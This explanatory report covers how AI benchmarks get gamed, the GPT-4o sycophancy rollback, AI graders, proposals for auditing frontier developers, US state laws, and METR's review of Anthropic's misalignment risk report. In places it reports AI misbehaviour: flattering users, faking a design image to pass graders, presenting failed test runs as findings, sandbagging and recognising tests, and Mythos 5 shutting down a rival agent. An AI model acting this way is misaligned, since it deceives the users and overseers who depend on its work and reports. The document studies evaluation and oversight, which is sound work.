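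To see how much a second attempt could help, the researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a provider allowed to keep the higher score would have gained four places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

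The size of the gain from more attempts is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. By the arithmetic behind the table, measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first result and 27 for the second. The gain is certainly positive, but neither figure is a good estimate of Meta's gain because its private scores never became public.

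Companies also got data from private tests. A company that runs its own model sees the questions visitors ask it, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data, Google 19.2%, and all 83 models with published weights a combined 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built to resemble the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This is the study's best evidence that a provider can tailor a model to the Arena without making it better in general, though it doesn't show that any company did so.

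Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed its models too rarely. They disclose this, and most of their figures come from records that others can check.

The Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed the study as soon as it appeared. It compared the simulation to claiming that a league's best basketball shooter owes his record to luck because all players share the same average. It also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a company actually releases. The first objection is partly right because choosing among real variants does find better models, as the table's last column shows. The second doesn't resolve the problem, since a company can still release whichever of its 27 versions had the luckiest votes, and only new votes after the release would correct the score.

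### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and announced that a version of one model, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the Arena, which put it in second place. Meta said in the small print that this was an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version people could download was different. When LMArena published a sample of the votes, readers saw that the experimental model wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The downloadable version later entered the leaderboard at about 32nd place.

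Some critics also accused Meta of training on test questions. Meta denied this, and the Arena result can be explained without it. A buyer who chose Maverick for its ranking would have received a different model from the one ranked. This resembles a host swapping one model for another, except that the developer itself made the swap.

LMArena responded that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that it was updating its policies to keep evaluations fair and reproducible. After *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it also agreed to revise how it chose which models to show, one of the study's five recommendations. But it rejected the most important one, a ban on withdrawing scores, arguing that a score is no use for a model that outsiders can't try. Hidden scores would still help readers interpret the published one, because a reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 could discount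 its score. Singh and colleagues had also proposed a public limit on private tests, for example three versions at a time. In the table's example, that limit would have kept the gain from luck under nine points.

Other testers have turned to held-out questions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many benchmarks into one index, raised the index's share of hidden tests from 20% to 40% and then to 45% in the autumn of 2026, according to *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a report by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. Epoch AI, a research group that also runs benchmarks, makes visitors prove they are human before reading its test records, which keeps web crawlers from copying them into training data. It publishes the models' work on only ten questions from FrontierMath, its set of hard mathematics problems.

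Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden requires trust in whoever holds them, a risk that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's original problems and could see most of them. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but the test was not fully held out from the company. Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes. When Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

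### An update that scored well and flattered its users

A company can make the same mistake with its own indicators. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

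The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

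The likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In the effort model's terms, the company had put more weight on a measured quality that competed with an unmeasured one.

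OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch even when the metrics were good. The last promise, which lets a broad, noisy indicator override narrow, exact ones, matters most because a sycophancy test covers only the fault OpenAI already knows about, while testers may notice the next one. The evidence for this remedy is thin, though. It comes from OpenAI's own account of one failure, which can't show how often testers' unease would have stopped a good update.

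### Two models with similar scores and different work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from how the same models perform on other benchmarks, and it warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field.

Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A buyer choosing a model for programming by overall score alone would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

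*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test, in which Epoch AI's staff gave models tasks from their own jobs. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks in five categories, including designing graphics, planning research projects, analysing data and drafting short articles. Graders checked each output against a list of what they would expect from an employee doing the same task. The score is the percentage of items the output met, and 100% means that Epoch AI could hand over the task.

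The two top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, because Epoch AI would reject or revise the work. The items a model misses may also be the hard ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check for a completed experiment and a written result could easily have passed this work.

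In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the successors to both leaders. The successors roughly tied on the Capabilities Index, but when people graded their work, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

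GPT-6.2 Astra's average was thus no higher than its predecessor's in October, although OpenAI advertised gains of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 points on its own test of office work. The two rounds may not be exactly comparable, but one would expect this pattern if the benchmarks rewarded something that matters less in Epoch AI's work.

The sample is small and comes from one employer. Across 11 tasks, a 17-point gap in the average is 187 points in total, which could come from a steady lead or from complete failure on two or three tasks. A law firm or a benefits agency might find a different gap, or none. The study does show that systems tied on a broad index can still differ greatly on the work a particular buyer needs.

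### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules players have to work out by playing. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Fable therefore leads by about nine points on the standard setup, but a buyer who compared Fable's score with Astra's adapted score would think Astra was 21 points ahead.

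MindStudio, a software company that reviewed the result of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, explains that the adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. A person playing a long game would likewise do better with notes than starting afresh at every move. If the product a customer buys also keeps its reasoning, the adapted score may be the more realistic of the two. But comparing it with scores from models that had no such help is a mistake.

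OpenAI's 5.5-point lead on Agents' Last Exam has a similar weakness. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" effort setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum, which uses more computing and costs more. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which another model had substituted for Fable. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, including the other nine could move its score by at most 3.7 points in either direction. That could shrink OpenAI's lead to less than two points, but not erase it.

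Which model leads can also depend on the effort setting. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis's index at its maximum setting, but at "xhigh" it ties with its rivals at 62.

A benchmark score also depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet test correctly in all five attempts. If every question were equally hard, a model that was right 91% of the time on a single attempt would get that result, and it would answer nearly every question correctly at least once in five attempts. A developer could therefore advertise the same performance as 62.5%, 91% or almost 100%.

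Even an outside tester can change the result by changing the mix of tests. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5.1 scored 66. Within a week, TRT Haber reports, the firm revised the index twice, dropping a test that had become too easy and adding others, which left the two models tied at 53 although neither had changed.

A contract that relies on a benchmark therefore has to specify the benchmark's version, the model's version and settings, the tools and memory the model may use, the number of attempts, and how to treat tasks that fail to run. For the benefits agency, these conditions should match those in which officials will use the system.

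### Using AI models as graders

An AI model can grade work faster than a person can, but in Hong's November study, models ranked their own output above better human work. If the agency used a developer's model to compare that developer's system with an experienced official, the model might well favor the system even if the official's work was better.

Tests on the Remote Labor Index show how far AI graders can go wrong. The benchmark gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the researchers used an AI judge instead, it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times the true rate of 6.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A buyer who paid for every project the AI judge accepted would have paid for more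 than 40, when only about 15 met the standard.

A grader has to open the files in professional software and inspect them to judge this work properly, which is also what AI agents do worst. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the design while the 3D model was flawed. A grader that looked only at the picture would have missed the flaws.

The AI judge did rank the models correctly, so its scores might help a buyer draw up a shortlist, though they aren't enough to decide what to pay for. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a set of anonymous notes, offers weaker evidence for AI grading. It reports that an AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time on complex work, when experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. But that grader was less reliable on strong models from its own developer. A provider that knows an AI will do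 the grading can also tune its model to score well with it. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is already very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, though this is a reviewer's impression.

A buyer that needs an AI grader can choose one from a company with no stake in the result and have people regrade a random sample of its verdicts. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the second grades would show how generous the AI grader is. The people regrading would have to open the files, or they would make the same mistakes as the AI grader.

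### Why buyers still need benchmarks

Still, a buyer who ignored benchmarks would probably choose worse. Once a benchmark exists, running it on another model takes little human work, whereas Hong and colleagues had to grade every graphic and draft themselves. Benchmarks also set every developer the same tasks, unlike the references and demonstrations that a vendor picks for its sales pitch.

Large gains on benchmarks often accompany real improvements. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's staff noticed the progress in their own work. They dropped a simple chart-making task from their study because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time,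 and they now partly automate that step.

Scores are much less dependable for choosing between close rivals, because the choice of tasks can decide which one ranks first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it found the model poor at software engineering. Epoch AI's hand grading put Astra well behind Fable 5.2, but both results can be right because they come from different tasks.

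GDPx also deliberately leaves out government work, so the benefits agency can learn little from its ranking about how well developers would handle disability claims. The agency could use public scores to narrow a dozen developers to three. It could then give all three the same few hundred old claims that none has seen, including a larger share of rare cases than usual, and have officials grade the results without knowing whose system produced them.

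## Rules proposed for auditing leading AI developers

The benefits agency can test three systems on its own old claims, but no buyer can test how well a developer guards its models against theft, or what it does when its staff find a danger. Governments care about these things on the public's behalf, and a clean record is weak evidence that a developer handles them well. If a developer's practices carried a 2% chance of a disaster each year, it would still have a 90% chance of avoiding one for five years. Some researchers therefore want outside auditors to examine the largest developers' internal practices, and Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly audits from 2028.

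The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and focus mainly on developers that keep their model weights private. An auditor would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harm arising from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

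Their eight design principles are that audits should:

1. cover all four kinds of risk
2. examine the company as a whole
3. state how much confidence the findings deserve
4. give auditors deep access under tight security
5. keep findings up to date
6. use independent experts
7. follow rigorous methods that others can trace
8. report results clearly

Brundage and colleagues checked the list of risks against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every case that involved a frontier system and caused serious harm. That is reassuring about familiar harms, but past incidents can't show whether the list covers a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

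### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state one of four levels of assurance, because an auditor who spends three weeks sending questions to a model can't vouch for the company behind it. The last column gives their view in January 2026, and its dates assume that investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Evidence the auditor needs | What the auditor can still miss | Feasibility |
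|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Differences between documents and practice; hidden models; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| 2: moderate | Months | A partial view of the models' inner workings; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
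| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; constant monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Not feasible; possibly late 2027 |

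At level 1, the auditor largely takes the company's word for what it can't see. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own safety tests as a back-check. That would expose invented results and selective reporting, though only in the areas sampled. Levels 3 and 4 are for principals that suspect deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need level 4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

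They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They count a review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, among the first level 1 audits. The review covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models.

### Letting the auditor choose the measures

A company that picks its own safety tests can pick the ones it already does well on. To reduce this problem, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to decide what to measure, how to draw out the behaviour and what counts as a failure. They offer little evidence that this works. They cite AEF-1, a standard from a forum of evaluation organisations, but that only shows what evaluators want. Nobody has compared audits using the auditor's measures with audits using the company's.

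*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons from auditing in other industries, gives examples of gaps in both internal audits and independent testing. Critics faulted Twitter, Facebook and HireVue for concentrating their internal audits on fairness and paying less attention to harder subjects such as privacy, misinformation and whether the product worked. A US government institute regularly ran independent tests of facial recognition products for years without measuring differences between racial groups. It began measuring them only after an audit by outside researchers, and then found that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

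The counter-argument is that developers know best where their systems are weak. A developer has seen the failed versions and the complaints, and may know of a useful measure that no auditor would think to ask for. Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, study when a provider would volunteer such a measure. In their model the principal can collect and verify any figure once it knows the figure exists. The events run as follows:

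1. The provider decides whether to disclose the measure. It has to decide before it knows the values, so it can't reveal only the flattering ones, and it can't lie about them.
2. The principal offers a price for the job. If it knows the measure, it can offer different prices for different values.
3. The provider learns what the job will cost and accepts or refuses.

If the job is worth *b* to the principal, and *F*(*p*) is the chance that the provider's cost is below the price *p*, the principal chooses *p* to maximise

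*F*(*p*) × (*b* − *p*).

At a higher price, more jobs get done, but the principal gains less from each. The provider keeps the difference between the price and its own cost.

Suppose the benefits agency orders repairs to its system. Each repair is worth $20,000 to the agency and costs the developer $4,000, $8,000, $15,000 or $17,000, with equal probability. The developer accepts any price that covers its cost. The table shows the agency's best offer and the average gain per repair requested, in thousands of dollars.

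| What the developer discloses | Best price | Repairs done | Agency's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 50% | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| A measure that picks out the two hardest repairs | 17 for those, 8 for the rest | 100% | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| A measure that picks out the easiest repair | 4 for that one, 8 for the rest | 50% | 7.0 | 0 |
| The measure of the hardest repairs, but wrong one time in ten | 17 if marked hard, 8 if not | 95% | 6.9 | 1.9 |

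If the agency can recognise hard repairs, it pays enough to get them done, and both sides gain. If it can recognise the easiest repair, it stops overpaying for that repair, and the developer loses its whole profit. The developer does best with a slightly unreliable measure, because the agency then sometimes pays the high price for an easy repair. Even so, the agency is better off than if it knew nothing.

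Wang and colleagues prove more general versions of these results. Providers prefer to reveal measures that clearly separate the most costly work from the rest, and to conceal measures that clearly separate the least costly work. In their example, a university tells a government funder how many low-income students it admits, because those students cost more to support, but not how much it expects to receive from private donors.

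The model concerns the cost of work and assumes the job is worth the same to the principal whatever the measure shows. Its results therefore don't cover a measure that reveals a dangerous AI model, and a developer has an obvious reason to hide such a measure. The study's only data are ride prices from Uber and Lyft, and three of the four authors held positions at Google, which develops AI itself.

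Still, based on the model, an auditor should expect a developer to readily explain why a safeguard is expensive, but to be less likely to mention a figure showing that the developer could fix a fault cheaply. The auditor should welcome suggestions but also search for measures that nobody has offered. Level 2 access would help, because incident records and staff interviews can reveal which figures the company itself tracks.

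### Tests that a developer wants its model to fail

Auditors also have to stop developers from preparing for their measures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run tests in a secure environment that the developer can't observe, and want companies to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Auditors could also plant recognisable items among the questions to check later whether a model had trained on them. There is some evidence that these steps are needed. Test questions have often leaked into training data, and companies that have let evaluators examine their models more deeply have often declined to promise that they wouldn't train on the test material. The evidence that these steps work is weaker. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried an environment that protects both sides' secrets, but only with small systems that no customer uses.

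Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but safety tests also give them a reason to want low ones, for example when the test measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A held-out test doesn't prevent this, because a model that hasn't seen the questions may still recognise that it is being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay by Gasser and colleagues (2026) in Issues in Science and Technology, says leading models can sometimes recognise tests.

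To overcome sandbagging, auditors may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, permission to retrain it, or access to its internal calculations. Brundage and colleagues therefore include checking for sandbagging at level 2.

An auditor who can choose measures after seeing the results can pick ones that please the client. Suppose a seriously flawed model has a 70% chance of failing each of five independent tests. The auditor will find at least one pass 83% of the time. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they test anything, as scientists do when they preregister a study.

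### When a sound finding about one model misleads

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four forms of it:

- The auditor examines the best-known model, while the company runs a riskier one internally or for a particular customer.
- The company later changes the software around the model, for example by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
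- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses a harmful request may still carry it out in small, innocent-looking steps.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the weights from a poorly guarded server and run the model without any safeguards.

A developer that expects auditors to examine one product has a reason to concentrate its care there and neglect the rest. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to examine the models and the software around them together with the computing hardware and its use, and the way the company makes decisions. Records of computing use can reveal a large model that the company never mentioned, because training one takes so much computing.

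Raji and colleagues give Clearview AI as an example of how a company can use a narrow finding. The facial recognition company advertised that it was 100% accurate for every demographic group under a civil liberties organisation's test method. The claim did not cover how the company had collected its pictures of faces, which was the subject of several legal actions.

The evidence for examining whole companies comes mostly from other industries. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. An auditor who examined only the parts would have missed that pressure, but the case can't show that an outside auditor would have found it in time. Brundage and colleagues know of no outside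 assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

Such an assessment would be a broad but noisy indicator because it rests on judgement, and its usefulness depends on how noisy it is. Brundage and colleagues propose testing this by giving several auditors the same evidence and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion.

### Findings and measures that go out of date

Developers change their systems so often that an audit finding may be wrong within weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model's version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. Auditors would examine management and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and monitor the software's behaviour automatically. This would make it harder for a developer to do well on the day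 of the audit and relax afterwards.

Aviation and information security already work partly this way. In AI, the evidence mainly shows that the problem exists. Evaluators have seen companies update a model during a test, or switch to a weaker one without notice when their computers were overloaded. Nobody has settled how large a change should cancel a finding. If even small changes cancel one, developers might postpone useful safety fixes to avoid another review.

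The measures can also stop working. Gasser and colleagues argue that when a test stops being useful, regulators usually build a harder one, but should also ask why it failed and whether it measured the right thing. They propose giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date, after which it would count only if someone had shown that it still measures what it was meant to. Between reviews, the overseer would look for four warning signs: scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, leading systems with scores that bunch together, rising scores without better results in use, and test material in training data.

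Gaming can make a test a much worse guide to which developers are safest, even if every score rises. Suppose developers' real safety has a standard deviation of 10 points, and their test scores also contain noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between score and safety is then 10/√(10² + 5²), or 0.89. If developers learn to game the test, and their gains from gaming have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation drops to 10/√(10² + 5² + 15²), or 0.53.

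A regulator could discover this only by measuring real safety in some other way, as the job-training experiment did for placement figures. It would also need more cases than there are leading developers. With eight developers, an observed correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to 0.9, so the regulator couldn't tell whether the test had decayed. Comparing many versions of each developer's models would help, though versions from one company resemble each other.

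The warning signs are also ambiguous. Scores may reach the top of the scale because the models have really improved. Gasser and colleagues regard decay under pressure as inevitable, a stronger claim than the mixed evidence from the job-training programme supports. The essay's advice to check is sound either way, though nobody has tried the full scheme. Its closest example is a rule for medical devices that use AI, under which the US Food and Drug Administration asks for a plan stating in advance which changes the device may undergo and how they will be tested.

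### Whose money the auditor depends on

Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. An AI auditor also needs the company's permission to see future models. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms, and keeping auditing separate from consulting. They cite as a warning the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from advising it.

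Rules for accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that limit because there are so few leading developers. If its only clients were five developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20%.

The money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry or the businesses that use the models. Brundage and colleagues require an outside source of payment at level 3 but don't recommend one. They admit that evidence on the alternatives is scarce and cite the Gujarat experiment as a rare exception, though it didn't test the effect of payment separately.

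They see particular promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. However, an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million would bear only a tenth of the harm from a $5 billion accident, so it would want an auditor to concentrate on smaller, more frequent claims. A public fund would suit catastrophic risks better, although the government would have to keep politics out of the choice of auditor.

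### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million dollars a year. The Illinois law applies its audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million audit would cost the smallest of them about 0.2% of revenue. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the lower levels, even though the estimates leave out staff time and delayed releases, which could cost more.

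Secrecy is a stronger objection to full access. An auditor could leak the model's weights or carry one developer's methods to another. Companies considering a merger already handle this problem by letting a small, separate team read sensitive files in a controlled room. AI auditors could do the same, and each auditor could see only part of the material. But dividing the material makes it harder for anyone to see the whole company, which was the reason for giving auditors full access.

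Auditors may also follow procedure at the risk of missing larger problems, a fault that inspectors of American financial audits have repeatedly criticised. Brundage and colleagues propose setting general aims, letting the methods change, and creating a body that audits the auditors. This body could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the licence of a firm that did poor work. A repeat audit would expose carelessness and fabricated findings, but not flaws in a checklist that both auditors followed.

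There are also very few qualified people. By a rough estimate in the proposal, only a few hundred work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another specialist evaluator, had 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues think the field could soon cover the lower levels by drawing on accounting firms, security testers and academics, but not the highest level for every developer. A law that required more audits than the field could do well would make the audits worse.

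Many of the authors stand to gain from the proposal. Brundage works for AVERI, an organisation that promotes frontier AI auditing, and others work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, all of which test, certify or insure AI or might do so. The paper lists these employers, states that not every author endorses every claim, and calls for independent studies of audit quality, but the conflict of interest remains. Raji and colleagues, who were at two universities, had already called for independent selection and payment of auditors, deep access and published results, so support for the main ideas doesn't come only from evaluators.

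The two groups differ over who should audit AI systems. Raji and colleagues emphasise that journalists, academics and campaigners uncovered many of the worst failures, often without the company's cooperation. A licensing scheme could favour a small group of approved firms. Brundage and colleagues partly address this concern by asking for legal protection for researchers who test systems in good faith.

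### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws for large frontier developers. None of the laws specifies a test, a score or a pass mark. Their numerical thresholds define which companies are covered and what counts as a catastrophe, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, explains that developers themselves define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, developers must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

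New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) lists almost the same subjects for the framework, including the developer's own thresholds and its approach to using outside assessors. Neither state requires an independent audit. Advocates pushed for an audit requirement in both, but lawmakers dropped it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

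Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The table compares the act with the proposal by Brundage and colleagues.

| | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | The auditor defines them | The developer sets its own risk thresholds; the auditor must explain the audit's method |
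| Gaming | Secret tests; measures fixed before the results | No specific rule |
| Scope | The whole company | Compliance with the framework and reporting rules, including internal controls |
| Expiry | Findings lapse after a material change | A new audit each year |
| Payment | From outside the audited company at level 3 | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |

The Illinois law has several strengths. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor must get the unredacted documents, and the lead auditor must sign the report, which has improved results in financial auditing. The developer must publish the report within 30 days. But the developer may black out trade secrets and security details, and the audit rules entitle state officials only to the redacted copy. The developer can also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents,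 which would make a later back-check difficult.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has done what its framework promises. This rewards modest promises, a weakness the American prison standards shared. Suppose one developer promises that outside experts will test every new model for 200 hours, and does this for nine models out of ten. Another promises "appropriate testing" and does very little. The auditor may have to report a deviation at the first company but not at the second.

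Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" rather than fixing a metric in statute, as New York City does for hiring software. A fixed metric could easily turn out worse. But Brundage and colleagues point out that no set of criteria for frontier AI is yet both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the established audit systems they surveyed had specific standards. They warn that corporate audits of environmental and social responsibility, which often lack such standards, risk approving whatever a company already does. How well the Illinois audits work therefore depends heavily on who writes the standards before 2028, and on whether developers dominate the work.

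The Illinois law carries light penalties. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A level 2 audit might cost at least as much as the first fine, so a developer that cared only about money would gain little by complying the first time. But most large developers also care about their reputation with customers and governments.

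All three laws apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold is also an indicator, and a developer that learned to build equally capable models with less computing could fall outside the laws. Brundage and colleagues therefore define frontier AI by its abilities, which are more closely tied to the danger but harder to measure.

The rules may change before the first audit. The US administration is promoting a single federal law in place of the states' separate ones. If the Illinois law survives, a state agency must report on it every year from January 2029 and may recommend changes. By its first report, the agency will have seen at most one round of audits, with the developers' redactions.

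## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

No law yet requires Anthropic to submit its safety claims to outside reviewers, but it has let METR examine several of them since October 2025. One review, from October 2026, concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. There is no settled way to measure this, so Anthropic had to argue from many partial indicators, and METR had to judge the argument.

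### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, mainly concerns two models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, as of mid-July, as low, up from very low in February. The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, links the change to the models' behaviour in tests designed to bring out dangerous tendencies. In one test, several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

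Anthropic's argument has five main steps:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about has a low expected harm.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model in every situation, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is very unlikely.
4. Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain situations has a low expected harm.
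5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent it.

The fifth step is weakest against the kind of misalignment that matters most, the kind in step three. Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to stop a model with that kind, though "likely" to stop harm from the kinds in steps two and four. The case therefore depends heavily on step-three misalignment being rare.

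### What METR could see, and on whose terms

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. A year earlier, Anthropic had also provided an internal review, written answers and interviews with staff for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

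Anthropic set the terms of the October review. It could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made some minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that none of these changes affected the conclusions.

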